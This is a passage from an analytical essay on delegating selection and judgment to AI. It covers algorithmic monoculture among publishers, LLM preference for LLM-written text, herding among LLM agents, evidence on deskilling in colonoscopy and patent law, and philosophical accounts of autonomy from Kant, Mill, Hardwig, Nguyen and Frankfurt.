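The loss comes from the second choice, because the publisher that chooses second from a shared ranking gets the program's second choice. If the publishers have separate editors who disagree about the best novel, the second publisher still gets its own editor's first choice, which in those cases is better on average than that editor's second. In this example, the best novel goes unpublished 11.6% of the time with two editors and 12.7% of the time with the shared program. If only one publisher adopts the program, it does well partly at its rival's expense,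 because it more often takes the best novel before the rival can choose.

The harm here is tiny, and it depends on the program being only slightly better than the editors. If the program put the best novel first 61% of the time, both publishers would be better off using it. Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples also show small effects. In one, the shared algorithm lowers the total value of the people hired by about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm's result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under Plackett–Luce, a different standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and under some other models it can help.

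Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how bad the loss could get. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that when each firm picks the source of advice that suits it best, the firms together still get at least half of the best total value possible. The proof assumes that no candidate has a negative value and that every ranking is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order. They call the result reassuring, but losing half of the value would be a disaster for most publishers. The small losses in the worked examples are more reassuring, though they come from small, simplified markets.

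The model also assumes that each candidate can work for only one firm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that this limits the harm, because firms that can't all hire the top-ranked person have to try people further down the list. The same applies to publishers buying exclusive rights, but not to playlists, since many of them can feature the same song. Monoculture should therefore reduce the variety of songs people hear more than the variety of work publishers print.

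### When selected work shapes what comes next

A selector's choices also affect later submissions, because authors notice what succeeds. Suppose 20% of submitted novels are unusual, and the selector accepts unusual novels at half the rate of conventional ones. If each year's authors imitate the novels accepted the year before, the unusual share of submissions falls to 11%, then 6%, then 3%. Authors who write what they like regardless would slow this decline.

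Retraining the selector can make the problem worse. If a publisher updates its program using only the books it accepted, the program has fewer unusual books to learn from each year and gets no data on how the rejected books would have sold. Generative models have a similar problem. In *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) warn that repeatedly training models on model-generated text and images can narrow the results to a few dominant traits. They think developers can avoid much of this, for example by pairing LLMs with methods that search for variety.

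People can drive the same process. Youngblood and colleagues describe research on 130,882 chains of images on Artbreeder, a website where users remix one another's AI-generated pictures. Users preferred to remix simple, familiar images, although more novel ones led to more popular remixes. The generator made some images easier to produce, but users chose which images to build on.

Authors who write for a machine selector may find that the easiest way to please it is to let an LLM do the writing. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had LLMs choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by an LLM. They showed each pair in both orders, and asked a few people to make the same choices. These are the results for descriptions by GPT-4:

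| Description | LLMs chose GPT-4's version | People chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| consumer products | 89% | 36% |
| scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| films | 70% | 58% |

This is direct evidence about selection, since the LLMs chose between finished texts. But both texts described the same item, so the result shows a preference for how LLMs present things, and doesn't show whose ideas are better. Only 13 people took part, six for each kind of item, and the LLMs are now old. The gap for products is too large to dismiss, but the other two are less certain. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, points out that the LLMs weren't told who had written which text, so they may not have been responding to authorship itself, though this makes little difference to an author whose descriptions keep losing. Laurito and colleagues fear a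 "gate tax", in which people have to pay for a good LLM to get past other people's LLMs.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed 21,828 choices made by LLMs and found little sign that each model prefers its own writing. Such a preference would lead selectors from different companies to favor different authors. The average advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. However, every LLM chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, so an author can write for all of these selectors at once.

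The evidence on AI and the range of scientific topics mostly concerns how researchers work, though it is often cited here too. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, using a language model to identify papers that used AI. It then converted papers into points in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers were working on the same topic without building on each other's results.

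Most of these researchers used AI to analyze data, not to choose what to study. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, which would explain a narrower range of topics even if no AI had selected them. The comparison also doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed, because AI papers were 0.75% of the total and the rest may have covered as wide a range as before. Hao and colleagues accept that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

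However, human selection could reinforce the pattern. In the study, researchers who used AI received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not. A program trained on citations, like the judge Tong and colleagues built, might learn to favor topics with plenty of data because those topics had attracted AI users.

*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) reports that when LLM agents choose on people's behalf, the choices become less distinctive and less diverse. On one measure, however, only agents that chose items one at a time scored below people, while those that chose them all at once scored about the same as people or slightly higher. Picking a whole list at once may make near-duplicates easier to avoid.

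### Whether fashion does the same thing

People copied one another long before they had recommender systems. Salganik, Dodds and Watts measured the effect of this copying in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). Their experiment, known as Music Lab, used a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others joined one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song.

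Seeing the counts made success more unequal in all eight worlds, with bigger hits and bigger flops. It also made success less predictable, because different songs became hits in different worlds. The songs that people liked most when choosing independently seldom did badly, and the least liked seldom did well, but almost any other result was possible. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity. Such a list is a simple recommender system, so the experiment already combined human imitation with machine selection.

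LLMs may imitate one another even more than people do. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues repeated the experiment with 13 LLMs, whose agents read lyrics and recommended songs. When agents could see earlier recommendations but the songs were in random order, their choices moved about nine times as far from their independent choices as people's had. When the songs were in order of popularity, they moved four times as far. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, later downloads moved back towards the songs that people liked independently, but the LLMs' recommendations did not consistently do the same.

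Stronger models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human result when the songs were in order of popularity. Today's best models might do better still. The comparison with people is also rough, because the agents couldn't hear the music and each had to consider exactly four songs.

A shared selector fails differently from fashion. In the Music Lab, a good song that flopped in one world could succeed in another, because early luck differed. If one program chose the songs in all eight worlds by their sound, early luck would no longer matter, but a song it underrated would flop in every world. Fashions also tend to pass, whereas a program's error lasts until somebody finds and fixes it, though correcting one program is easier than changing the habits of a million listeners.

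Culture had become less varied without machine selection, so it would be wrong to compare machine selection with a world of independent tastes. In Go, according to Youngblood and colleagues, the variety of opening moves peaked in the early 1980s and then declined as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. This decline began long before computers could beat professionals. A program that judges each song by its sound could add variety if it replaced a popularity chart, but the greater danger is that it replaces fifty editors with different blind spots.

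### Using several selectors

One remedy is for different institutions to use different selectors. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a second independent ranking often leads to a better second choice. But the tests of shared errors and shared taste suggest that buying LLMs from different companies may provide little of this benefit.

In the example of plotless novels, ten publishers with the same blind spot lost 7% of good unusual novels. Adding ten more publishers like them would reduce the loss to 2.4%, while adding just one that missed 30% of novels, whether or not they had plots, would reduce it to 2.1%. One editor with different taste can therefore help more than ten extra programs trained on similar records.

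Variety can reduce accuracy. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer could hire one person. Employers did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen LLM. Among the arrangements with LLMs, they did best when they used the latest models from several companies, although those models' mistakes were more alike than those of a random mix of old and new models. Applicants who found jobs were happiest with their employers when all employers used the same LLM, because the favored applicants had more offers to choose from.

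Each selector must also be able to put ideas forward on its own. A publisher that averages five programs' scores into one ranking is back to a single selector, and a novel that only one program rates highly will usually lose. If each program nominates four novels instead, the publisher will read that novel, but someone still has to recognize its quality. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) makes a similar point about teams of LLMs, where more diverse answers help only if the final judge is good enough to find the best one.

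### Choosing at random among good candidates

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that chance should play a part when machine predictions help allocate something scarce. For example, an editor could use a program to pick the best hundred manuscripts out of a thousand, then choose twenty of those at random to read.

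Suppose ten editors with perfect taste share a pile of a thousand manuscripts and a program whose scores correlate with quality at 0.5, as in the earlier slush-pile example. If each editor reads the program's top twenty, they all read the same manuscripts, and the best one is about 2.9 standard deviations above average. If each instead reads twenty drawn at random from the top hundred, together they read about 89 different manuscripts, and the best is about 3.1 standard deviations above average. However, the best manuscript each editor finds falls from 2.9 to about 2.5. The group gains because each editor accepts a worse list, so a publisher has little reason to do this alone.

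The editors could do better still by dividing the top two hundred among themselves, but rival publishers would have to agree on who reads what, which a lottery doesn't require. A lottery also reduces the reward for gaming the program, because an author already in the top hundred gains nothing from a higher score. But authors just below the cutoff still have a strong reason to game it, and an unusual novel that the program ranks 600th never enters the draw.

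### Sending uncertain cases to people

A program can also decide the easy cases and leave the rest to people. This works best when the program's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, as it was in Gong and colleagues' study of journal tiers. The drawback is the time people need for the remaining cases. If a program screens a thousand manuscripts for a publisher and sends the editor the fifth it is least certain about, she has 200 to read and time for only twenty.

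A bigger problem is that a program can be confident and wrong, particularly about work unlike anything in its records. Using a second LLM and calling in a person when the two disagree would catch some of these errors. But in Kim's multiple-choice tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In those cases, this check would not have called in a person.

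Editors therefore also need to read some of the confident rejections. Suppose the 980 manuscripts that the program rejects include ten excellent ones. An editor who reads 49 of the 980 at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If she does this for six such piles, the chance rises to about 95%. She will find only a few of the excellent manuscripts this way, but she can learn from them what the program tends to miss and retrain it. She should read without seeing the scores, since the screeners at MIT Solve agreed with GPT-4 much more often once they had seen its recommendation.

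## Whether people lose the ability to judge

Reading a sample of the manuscripts a program rejected helps only if the editor can still recognize a good one. She learned to do that as a junior by recommending books, watching how critics and readers received them, and correcting her idea of what to look for. Once a program does the choosing, she gets less of this practice, and a beginner who starts out with the program may get almost none.

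Artistic taste seems to develop in a similar way. In *But where does taste come from?*, Lemmer-Webber (2026) argues that people develop it by trying things, failing, and discovering that they dislike what they expected to like. She quotes a blogger who, after a year of working with AI text daily, found its cadence in their own prose. In *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, Cline (2026) argues that lawyers build a mental map of how cases relate by slowly following citations, and that reviewing material someone else has organized does not replace this.

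People who practice judging without AI also get incomplete feedback. An editor sees how her published books did but seldom learns what happened to the ones she rejected, so long experience can make her confident about rejections she has never had to check.

People who delegate judgment to AI may accept its mistakes, lose a skill they once had, or never acquire it. Accepting bad advice shows up while people are using the AI, but a missing skill shows up only when they have to work without the AI. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, calls deskilling, or losing a skill, the most visible harm to learners because they do worse on assessments they used to pass. Never learning the skill is harder to detect because the trainee has no earlier result to compare.

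### Accepting faulty advice

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people notice when an AI is wrong. In their first experiment, 359 people answered seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

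Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because some of them would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. Accuracy is a better measure. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong.

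The average of those last two figures is 51%, so even a chatbot that was wrong half the time slightly improved people's scores. Their confidence rose more, from 65% to 77%, but they were bad at telling which answers to reject. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These people rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the others. An editor rarely gets such quick feedback on whether a book she turned down was good.

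These puzzles test reasoning rather than judgment, because each has one right answer. The MIT Solve experiment came closer to testing judgment, but nobody knew which of GPT-4's recommendations were faulty.

Medical research shows that people can follow bad AI advice and also ignore good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review, describes a trial in which wrong AI advice misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy. In the review's only randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

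### Losing a skill

The most discussed evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics for about three months before and three months after they introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies from the two periods, all done without AI, though in the second period the same doctors used AI on other days. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

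A change in patients, rather than lost skill, may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of procedures nearly doubled. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall, but the patients may have differed in other ways. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure barely changed. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, a lower rate than they had achieved before they started using it. AI may have made them worse overall, but a change in patients could explain both the fall and this lower rate more simply.

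*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before the period and 27.2% after it. That difference could easily be chance, but the results are also consistent with a fall to about 23%. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Doctors may therefore become less attentive while they have AI and recover afterwards.

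A three-year study at a single center was more encouraging. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in procedures without AI, and the others showed no significant change.

All three studies test perception. Spotting a growth takes careful looking, and a laboratory can confirm what it was. None of the studies measured judgment, such as deciding whether a frail 85-year-old should have the procedure at all.

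The best test of judgment so far involves patent lawyers. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned lawyers at US firms to work with or without an AI drafting tool for three months. Of the 133 lawyers who took part, 91 finished (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*). The tool improved their drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90.

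After three months in which some of the lawyers used AI, all of them reviewed and corrected patent drafts without it. This task requires judgment about, for example, how much a patent should leave ambiguous. The newsletter The Signal reports that lawyers who had used AI did 0.32 standard deviations better than those who had not, and that the difference among senior lawyers was 0.45. Using AI apparently did not weaken the senior lawyers' judgment, and may have improved it.

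### Never acquiring it

The junior lawyers in the same trial did less well when they reviewed drafts without using AI. AI improved their own drafts more than it improved the seniors', but as reviewers they did no better on average than juniors who had never had the tool, although more of them did well and more did badly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, quotes Autor warning young professionals to "beware of the illusion of competence".

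The warning is sensible, but the trial is weak evidence for it. A Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), notes that only 24 juniors did the unaided review, and only 7 of them had worked without AI. Comparing 17 people with 7 gives a margin of error of roughly 0.9 standard deviations in either direction. The juniors could have gained as much as the seniors did, or lost that much, without the trial detecting it. Google also paid for the trial and supplied the tool.

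Experiments on learning have larger samples, but most test recall or problem solving after a single session. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that after 10 to 15 minutes of AI help, people did worse on their own and gave up sooner. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment in which software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz.

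Other experiments found that AI helped people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), one study session without AI raised test scores by 1.02 standard deviations, and access to AI added about a quarter of that. A smaller gain remained a week later. People who asked AI for hints or explanations generally retained more than those who asked it for answers, but they chose how to use it, so they may have been keener to learn.

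A trial with about 100 law students came closer to testing judgment, because the students had to apply legal rules to a case. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz says in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that students who used AI early did better later, even without it. However, Midwest Frontier AI points out that the comparison group also used AI, as a final editor.

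*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the longest record of learners, followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming practice website from 2018 to 2025. Skill grew more slowly where signs of AI use were stronger, except among people who had qualified for elite contests. That fits the worry about beginners, though people who were already losing interest may have turned to AI more.

### Supervising a better judge

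A right to veto a program's decisions is useful only if the person who holds it can tell which ones are wrong. Suppose a program makes 1,000 decisions about manuscripts and an editor checks them all. When she is in practice, she catches 80% of the program's mistakes and wrongly overturns 5% of its good decisions. When she is out of practice, she catches 50% of the mistakes and wrongly overturns 10% of the good decisions.

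| Program and editor | Program's mistakes | Mistakes she corrects | Good decisions she overturns | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| program 90% right, editor in practice | 100 | 80 | 45 | 65 |
| program 90% right, editor out of practice | 100 | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| program 98% right, editor in practice | 20 | 16 | 49 | 53 |

The editor's veto over the program's decisions at first removes about a third of the mistakes, but once she is out of practice, it adds more than it removes. A better program also makes her job harder. If it is right 98% of the time, even an editor in full practice does harm unless she vetoes only when she is very sure. She also sees only one mistake in every 50 decisions, which gives her little practice at spotting them. If she stops using the veto, an observer can't tell whether she agrees with the program or can no longer judge its work.

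There is little direct evidence that people are losing the ability to judge. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times and found that by the last survey, AI consultation on difficult problems had reached 74.0%, while confidence in checking its answers to complex problems was 59.1%. Both figures are self-reported, and confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy, as it was for Shaw and Nave's participants.

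A supervisor does not always need the delegate's skill. A publisher, for example, can check a sales forecast against actual sales. But when no test can settle which of two novels is better, somebody has to be able to judge whether the program chose well. Not everyone needs to keep that ability. A publisher could keep a few editors in practice by having them read some manuscripts before seeing the program's scores, including a random sample of the rejected ones, which somebody should be reading anyway.

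### Whether the loss would matter

People have lost many skills without missing them, such as doing long division quickly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) contrasts the thin evidence that AI erodes skills with a much larger body of evidence against deskilling from earlier technologies. This is a good reply to worries about deskilling where results are easy to check. Someone who has forgotten long division can check a calculator's answer by multiplying, but an editor who has lost her judgment has no similar way to check a program's editorial choices.

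People might also learn by watching a better judge. Go players improved after AlphaGo, and the game designers who watched an AI work made slightly better games afterwards. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes 12 trainee radiologists learning to read ultrasound images. Those who studied alone scored 38, those who trained with AI scored 52, and those with an expert teacher scored 54. But ultrasound diagnoses and Go moves have outcomes to learn from. *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths* pooled 12 randomized trials and found that AI-assisted training beat traditional teaching for surgical and other invasive procedures, but made no significant difference for assessment and diagnosis.

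The people whose unaided work improved most, such as the senior patent lawyers and the best endoscopists, were already skilled. If learning from a better judge takes some judgment, AI may help today's experts more than their successors.

People could spend the time they save on harder choices. In a Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez reviews, AI support cut the work of reading scans by 44%, while detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. The review includes no figures on how the radiologists used the extra time. The software engineers who learned with AI did not even finish significantly faster. Easy cases may also prepare people for hard ones. An editor who reads only the twenty closest calls never sees the ordinary manuscripts that would help her recognize an unusual one.

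### What a long-term study would measure

The patent trial lasted three months, but editors take years to train, so a better study would randomly assign new editors, lawyers or grant reviewers to work with or without AI for several years. It would test everyone without AI at the start and once a year. The tests should use cases whose outcomes become known later, because scoring people on agreement with the AI would reward those who had learned to imitate it. They should also include unusual cases and some faulty AI verdicts, to measure whether people could still supervise the AI.

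Researchers would need to randomize both whether people have AI and how they use it. People in one group could record their own verdict before seeing the AI's, while those in another saw the AI's first. At the end, everyone should work without AI for a few months to show whether any lost skill comes back. The researchers should also record what people did with the time they saved.

Reliably detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 trainees in each group. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), the registered plan for the patent trial, allowed for up to 350 lawyers at all levels, but far fewer took part. Keeping one group from using AI for years might be even harder than recruiting enough trainees. Many ICML reviewers used an LLM after agreeing not to, even though the agreement covered only a single conference.

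## Whether delegating judgment reduces a person's autonomy

Suppose a program chooses novels at least as well as an editor would, and she stays in practice by reading some manuscripts without its scores. Bad choices and fading skill are then no longer concerns, but she may still have lost some autonomy, because she governs less of her working life by reasons and values she accepts as her own. Most arguments for this view come from philosophers who were not writing about AI, and these arguments count against some kinds of delegation much more than others.

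### Using one's own understanding

Kant, in *An Answer to the Question* (1784), his essay on enlightenment, defines immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance. He blames people for it when they lack the courage to think for themselves rather than the ability. His examples are a book that understands for him, a spiritual adviser who has a conscience for him, and a doctor who judges his diet. "I need not think, so long as I can pay," he writes. In steps, the argument is roughly this:

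1. People who are able to use their own understanding ought to use it.
2. Someone who adopts another's verdict on a question she could have answered herself is not using hers.
3. So she ought not to adopt the verdict, even if it is correct.

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill explains why a correct verdict might not be enough. He was writing about custom, which he thought deserved some weight as evidence of what other people had learned. But he worried that a custom may rest on narrow experience or may not suit the person who follows it. A program that judges well and learns each user's preferences would remove both worries. Mill's remaining objection is that people develop perception, judgment and even moral preference only by making choices. He grants that someone could stay on a good path without making any, but asks what his "comparative worth as a human being" would then be.

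Mill imagines machines in human form that build houses, fight battles, try court cases and say prayers, and he thinks exchanging people for them would be a considerable loss. But that example is about replacing people, and an editor who delegates her first reading still makes other choices. Mill says people exercise their faculties in proportion to how much of their conduct they decide for themselves. This counts against delegating most of one's decisions, but not necessarily against delegating any particular one. A father who lets a program choose the family's films may have more time to think about his children's schooling.

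In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argues that people should not always think for themselves. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car needs its carburetor rebuilt and that his irregular heartbeat has a particular medical cause, all without having the evidence. He could investigate some of these beliefs, but he does not have time to investigate them all. If he tried, his beliefs would be cruder and less reliable than if he had trusted experts. On his account, a patient has good reason to accept a diagnosis if he has good reason to think that the doctor has good reason for it, even if he could not understand the doctor's reasons.

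Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, whose teams measured 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

Kant and Hardwig disagree less than their examples about doctors suggest. Kant blames only people who could have managed without help, so he need not object when a patient who can't interpret a heart recording relies on a doctor. Hardwig grants that relying on experts undermines a person's intellectual autonomy, but thinks a rational person accepts this.

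A person who delegates a judgment can still keep some autonomy over it. *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, distinguishes direct from indirect autonomy. Someone has direct autonomy over a judgment if she grasps the reasons for it, and indirect autonomy if she grasps only her reasons for trusting its source. Nobody can have more than indirect autonomy over most of science. An editor who has checked five years of a program's sales forecasts has indirect autonomy over the next one, but an editor who follows the forecasts because her employer bought the program does not.

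Hardwig limits his argument in two ways that matter for AI. It covers only questions on which there is evidence, which include sales forecasts but may not include whether a sad ending is better than a happy one. He also allows people to reject an expert who is biased or acting in bad faith, and thinks this matters more for laypeople because they can't test the expert's arguments. For example, a platform that earns money from viewing time has a financial interest in advising someone to watch another episode.

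### Why deference seems worse in ethics and art

People take pills on a doctor's word, but it would be odd to call a Thelonious Monk recording brilliantly complex only because a jazz expert said so. It would be worse to end a friendship because an adviser called the friend's behavior unforgivable, without seeing for oneself what was wrong with it. Yet if questions about art and morality have correct answers, and some people are better at finding them, deferring to those people should be as sensible as deferring to a doctor.

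One response is that moral questions have no correct answers. As Nguyen reports, Sarah McGrath has argued that people's reluctance to defer to moral experts is a serious challenge to moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. Some philosophers conclude that moral judgments express a person's commitments instead of reporting facts. If they are right, it makes little sense to assume that a machine judges moral questions more accurately than a person does.

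Robert Hopkins suggests a less drastic explanation for the reluctance, which is that moral and aesthetic judgments require people to grasp the grounds for themselves. Suppose a woman apologizes to her sister because a chatbot told her she had behaved badly. She has done the right thing, but she may be unable to say what she is sorry for, and she may behave the same way again. The chatbot could help by pointing out that she read her sister's letters. If she then sees for herself why that was wrong, she no longer has to take the chatbot's verdict on trust.

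Moral experts are also harder to identify than medical experts, because moral advice has no agreed measure of success. So even if there were moral facts, it would be hard to confirm that a machine judged moral questions well.

Philosophers disagree about whether art or ethics demands more independent judgment. Julia Driver thinks ethics does, because people happily act on film recommendations. Robert Howell thinks the demands are equal. Nguyen thinks art demands more. He would be relieved if ethicists agreed on the right theory and published convincing arguments for it, though he would still want to judge the arguments himself. But he would be sad if literary scholars published an analysis that settled every question about James Joyce's *Ulysses*, and he would not want to read it. These are one philosopher's reactions, but a plausible reason for the difference is that a moral mistake usually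 hurts somebody, while a mistaken opinion of *Ulysses* seldom does.

### When working out the answer is the point

Nguyen explains why people are reluctant to defer to others about art by comparing appreciation to a game. Players try to win, but they often play for the sake of playing. Similarly, he thinks people try to judge a work correctly because they value the close attention this requires.

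1. The main value of appreciating a work lies in working out what to think of it.
2. Someone who adopts another's verdict skips that work.
3. So she misses the main value, even if the verdict is correct.

A person who adopts a machine's aesthetic verdict instead of forming her own is like a marathon runner who takes a taxi to the finish line, because she skips the activity that she set out to do. This argument doesn't assume that taste is subjective or that the machine's verdict would be worthless. In *Art as a Shelter from Science* (2023), Nguyen argues that people could use other people's aesthetic verdicts but have adopted social norms against it.

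Explanations don't solve the problem as easily as they did for the woman who read her sister's letters. Nguyen imagines Brandon, who follows an audio tour in every museum. He looks only at the details the tour mentions and accepts its judgment of a painting once he can see the qualities it describes. His opinions are sound and he has seen the evidence for them, but he never decides where to look or what a painting might mean. A chatbot that explains a film scene by scene could put any viewer in Brandon's position.

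Brandon's mistake is to stop where the guide stops. Nguyen sees nothing wrong with relying on experts to find films worth watching, or with rewatching a film after reading critics. If two friends disagree about the animated film *Paprika*, citing its 83% score on the review site Rotten Tomatoes would only cut the discussion short. An AI's contrary opinion could likewise be a good reason to rewatch the film, but not to change one's mind immediately.

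Appreciation may not have to work like a game, since people can enjoy looking closely at a painting without trying to reach a verdict, but they still have to do the looking themselves. More importantly, as Nguyen accepts, the argument applies only where the activity matters more than the answer. An art historian tracing how a style spread may defer to colleagues because she needs the right answer. A doctor who loves difficult diagnoses can't justify refusing to use a more accurate program, because the patient's health matters more than his enjoyment of the puzzle.

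Scientists are supposed to think for themselves about their own specialty, even though science, like medicine, seems at first to be a field where people should defer to experts. Nguyen, following Finnur Dellsén, explains that a scientist might be right more often if she always followed the consensus, but a consensus is useful to everyone else only if the experts reached it independently.

Suppose 11 researchers are each right about a question 70% of the time, and a program is right 80% of the time. Each researcher would do better by following the program. But if their errors are independent, the majority is right about 92% of the time, so the field does worse if they all follow the program. Real researchers share some errors, which would shrink this advantage. If the program were right 95% of the time, the field would do better by following it than the majority. Dellsén's argument therefore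 supports independent judgment for the sake of the field's results, not a researcher's right to keep choosing badly because she enjoys choosing.

### Preferences that a selector helped to form

So far, the person has known what she wanted. Often she doesn't, which gives rise to another argument:

1. People discover much of what they value by choosing and living with the results.
2. A selector that chooses for them removes some of these opportunities.
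3. What it offers them also changes what they come to like.
4. So, over time, it may satisfy preferences that are less and less their own.

Mill had a similar fear about conformity. He wrote that people who only ask what others in their position do end up with "no nature to follow".

Nguyen's story about food supports the first premise but makes the conclusion less certain. He used to live on TV dinners and fast food, and liked anything crunchy and salty. Then he traveled with a friend who knew more about food, and his taste changed. Back in his small town, he enjoyed fewer of the meals he could get, but he thought his life had improved. A recommender system trained on his earlier choices might have kept finding him better fish sticks, and he would have been satisfied with them.

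But the friend shaped his preferences too, and he does not seem to think the new ones are any less his own. Everyone gets some of their tastes from parents, friends and the books at their local library, so influence alone can't make a preference inauthentic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* says that all accounts of autonomy try to separate influences that undermine it from those that merely play a part in a person's decisions. It calls the distinction "extremely elusive", although nearly everyone agrees that brainwashing and addiction undermine autonomy.

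### Whether endorsement is enough

The philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin offer a test of autonomy, which is whether a person endorses what moves her. On Frankfurt's 1971 account, as Whittingham summarizes it in a thesis on autonomy, people act autonomously when they act in line with their higher-order volitions, which are desires about which desires should move them. A man who craves a drink but wishes the craving did not move him is not acting autonomously when he gives in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* points out that Frankfurt was writing about free will, and that other philosophers later adopted his account as a model of autonomy.

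The account supports a good reply to Kant and Mill about delegation. Suppose a woman is tired of spending half of every evening choosing a film and, after thinking about it, decides to let a program choose. She has used her own understanding to decide what deserves her attention, and it would be strange to call her freer if she had to keep scrolling.

The reply is weaker if the program helped to produce her approval. Suppose she did not think about the arrangement at the start, but says after five years that she is happy with it. By then the program has influenced which films she likes, and perhaps how much she minds not choosing them. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) divides accounts like these into structural ones, such as Frankfurt's, and procedural ones, such as Dworkin's. Roughly, autonomy depends on how a person's desires fit together now in structural accounts, and on how she came to accept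 them in procedural accounts.

On a purely structural account, her approval counts whatever caused it. That seems too generous, especially given Frankfurt's later position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he came to rely on a person's satisfaction with her motives, meaning an absence of "restlessness or resistance". A program could produce this satisfaction by never showing her anything that might make her restless.

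Theories also differ over what it means to endorse a desire. Killmister's *The Woody Allen Puzzle* lists possible answers, including having a second-order desire, taking the desire as a reason for action, and not feeling alienated from it. A viewer who has never thought about the program might pass the last test, but she has not really decided to delegate.

Dworkin's stricter account requires "procedural independence", which means that a person's reflection must be free from manipulation, coercion and similar interference (*Autonomy, ethical*, Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He later emphasized whether a person can question her desires, instead of requiring that she identify with them. On this view, the woman's approval is still valid after five years of recommendations, unless the program misled her or left her unable to imagine choosing differently.

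She may still be autonomous even if her approval is poor evidence that the program chose well. Suppose she comes to love whatever kind of film she sees most. She would then have approved of the program whether it started her on documentaries or comedies. A child of musicians who grows up to love music is in much the same position.

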